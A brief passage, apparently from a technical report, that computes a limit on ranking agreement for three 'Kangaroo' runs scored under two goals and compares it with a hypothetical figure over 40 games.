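For the three Kangaroo runs, the two goals give different orderings for two of the three pairs, so the limit is 0.67. If *d* were 0.1 across the 40 games, the limit would be 0.95, and ordinary disagreement among the raters would probably be the larger obstacle.
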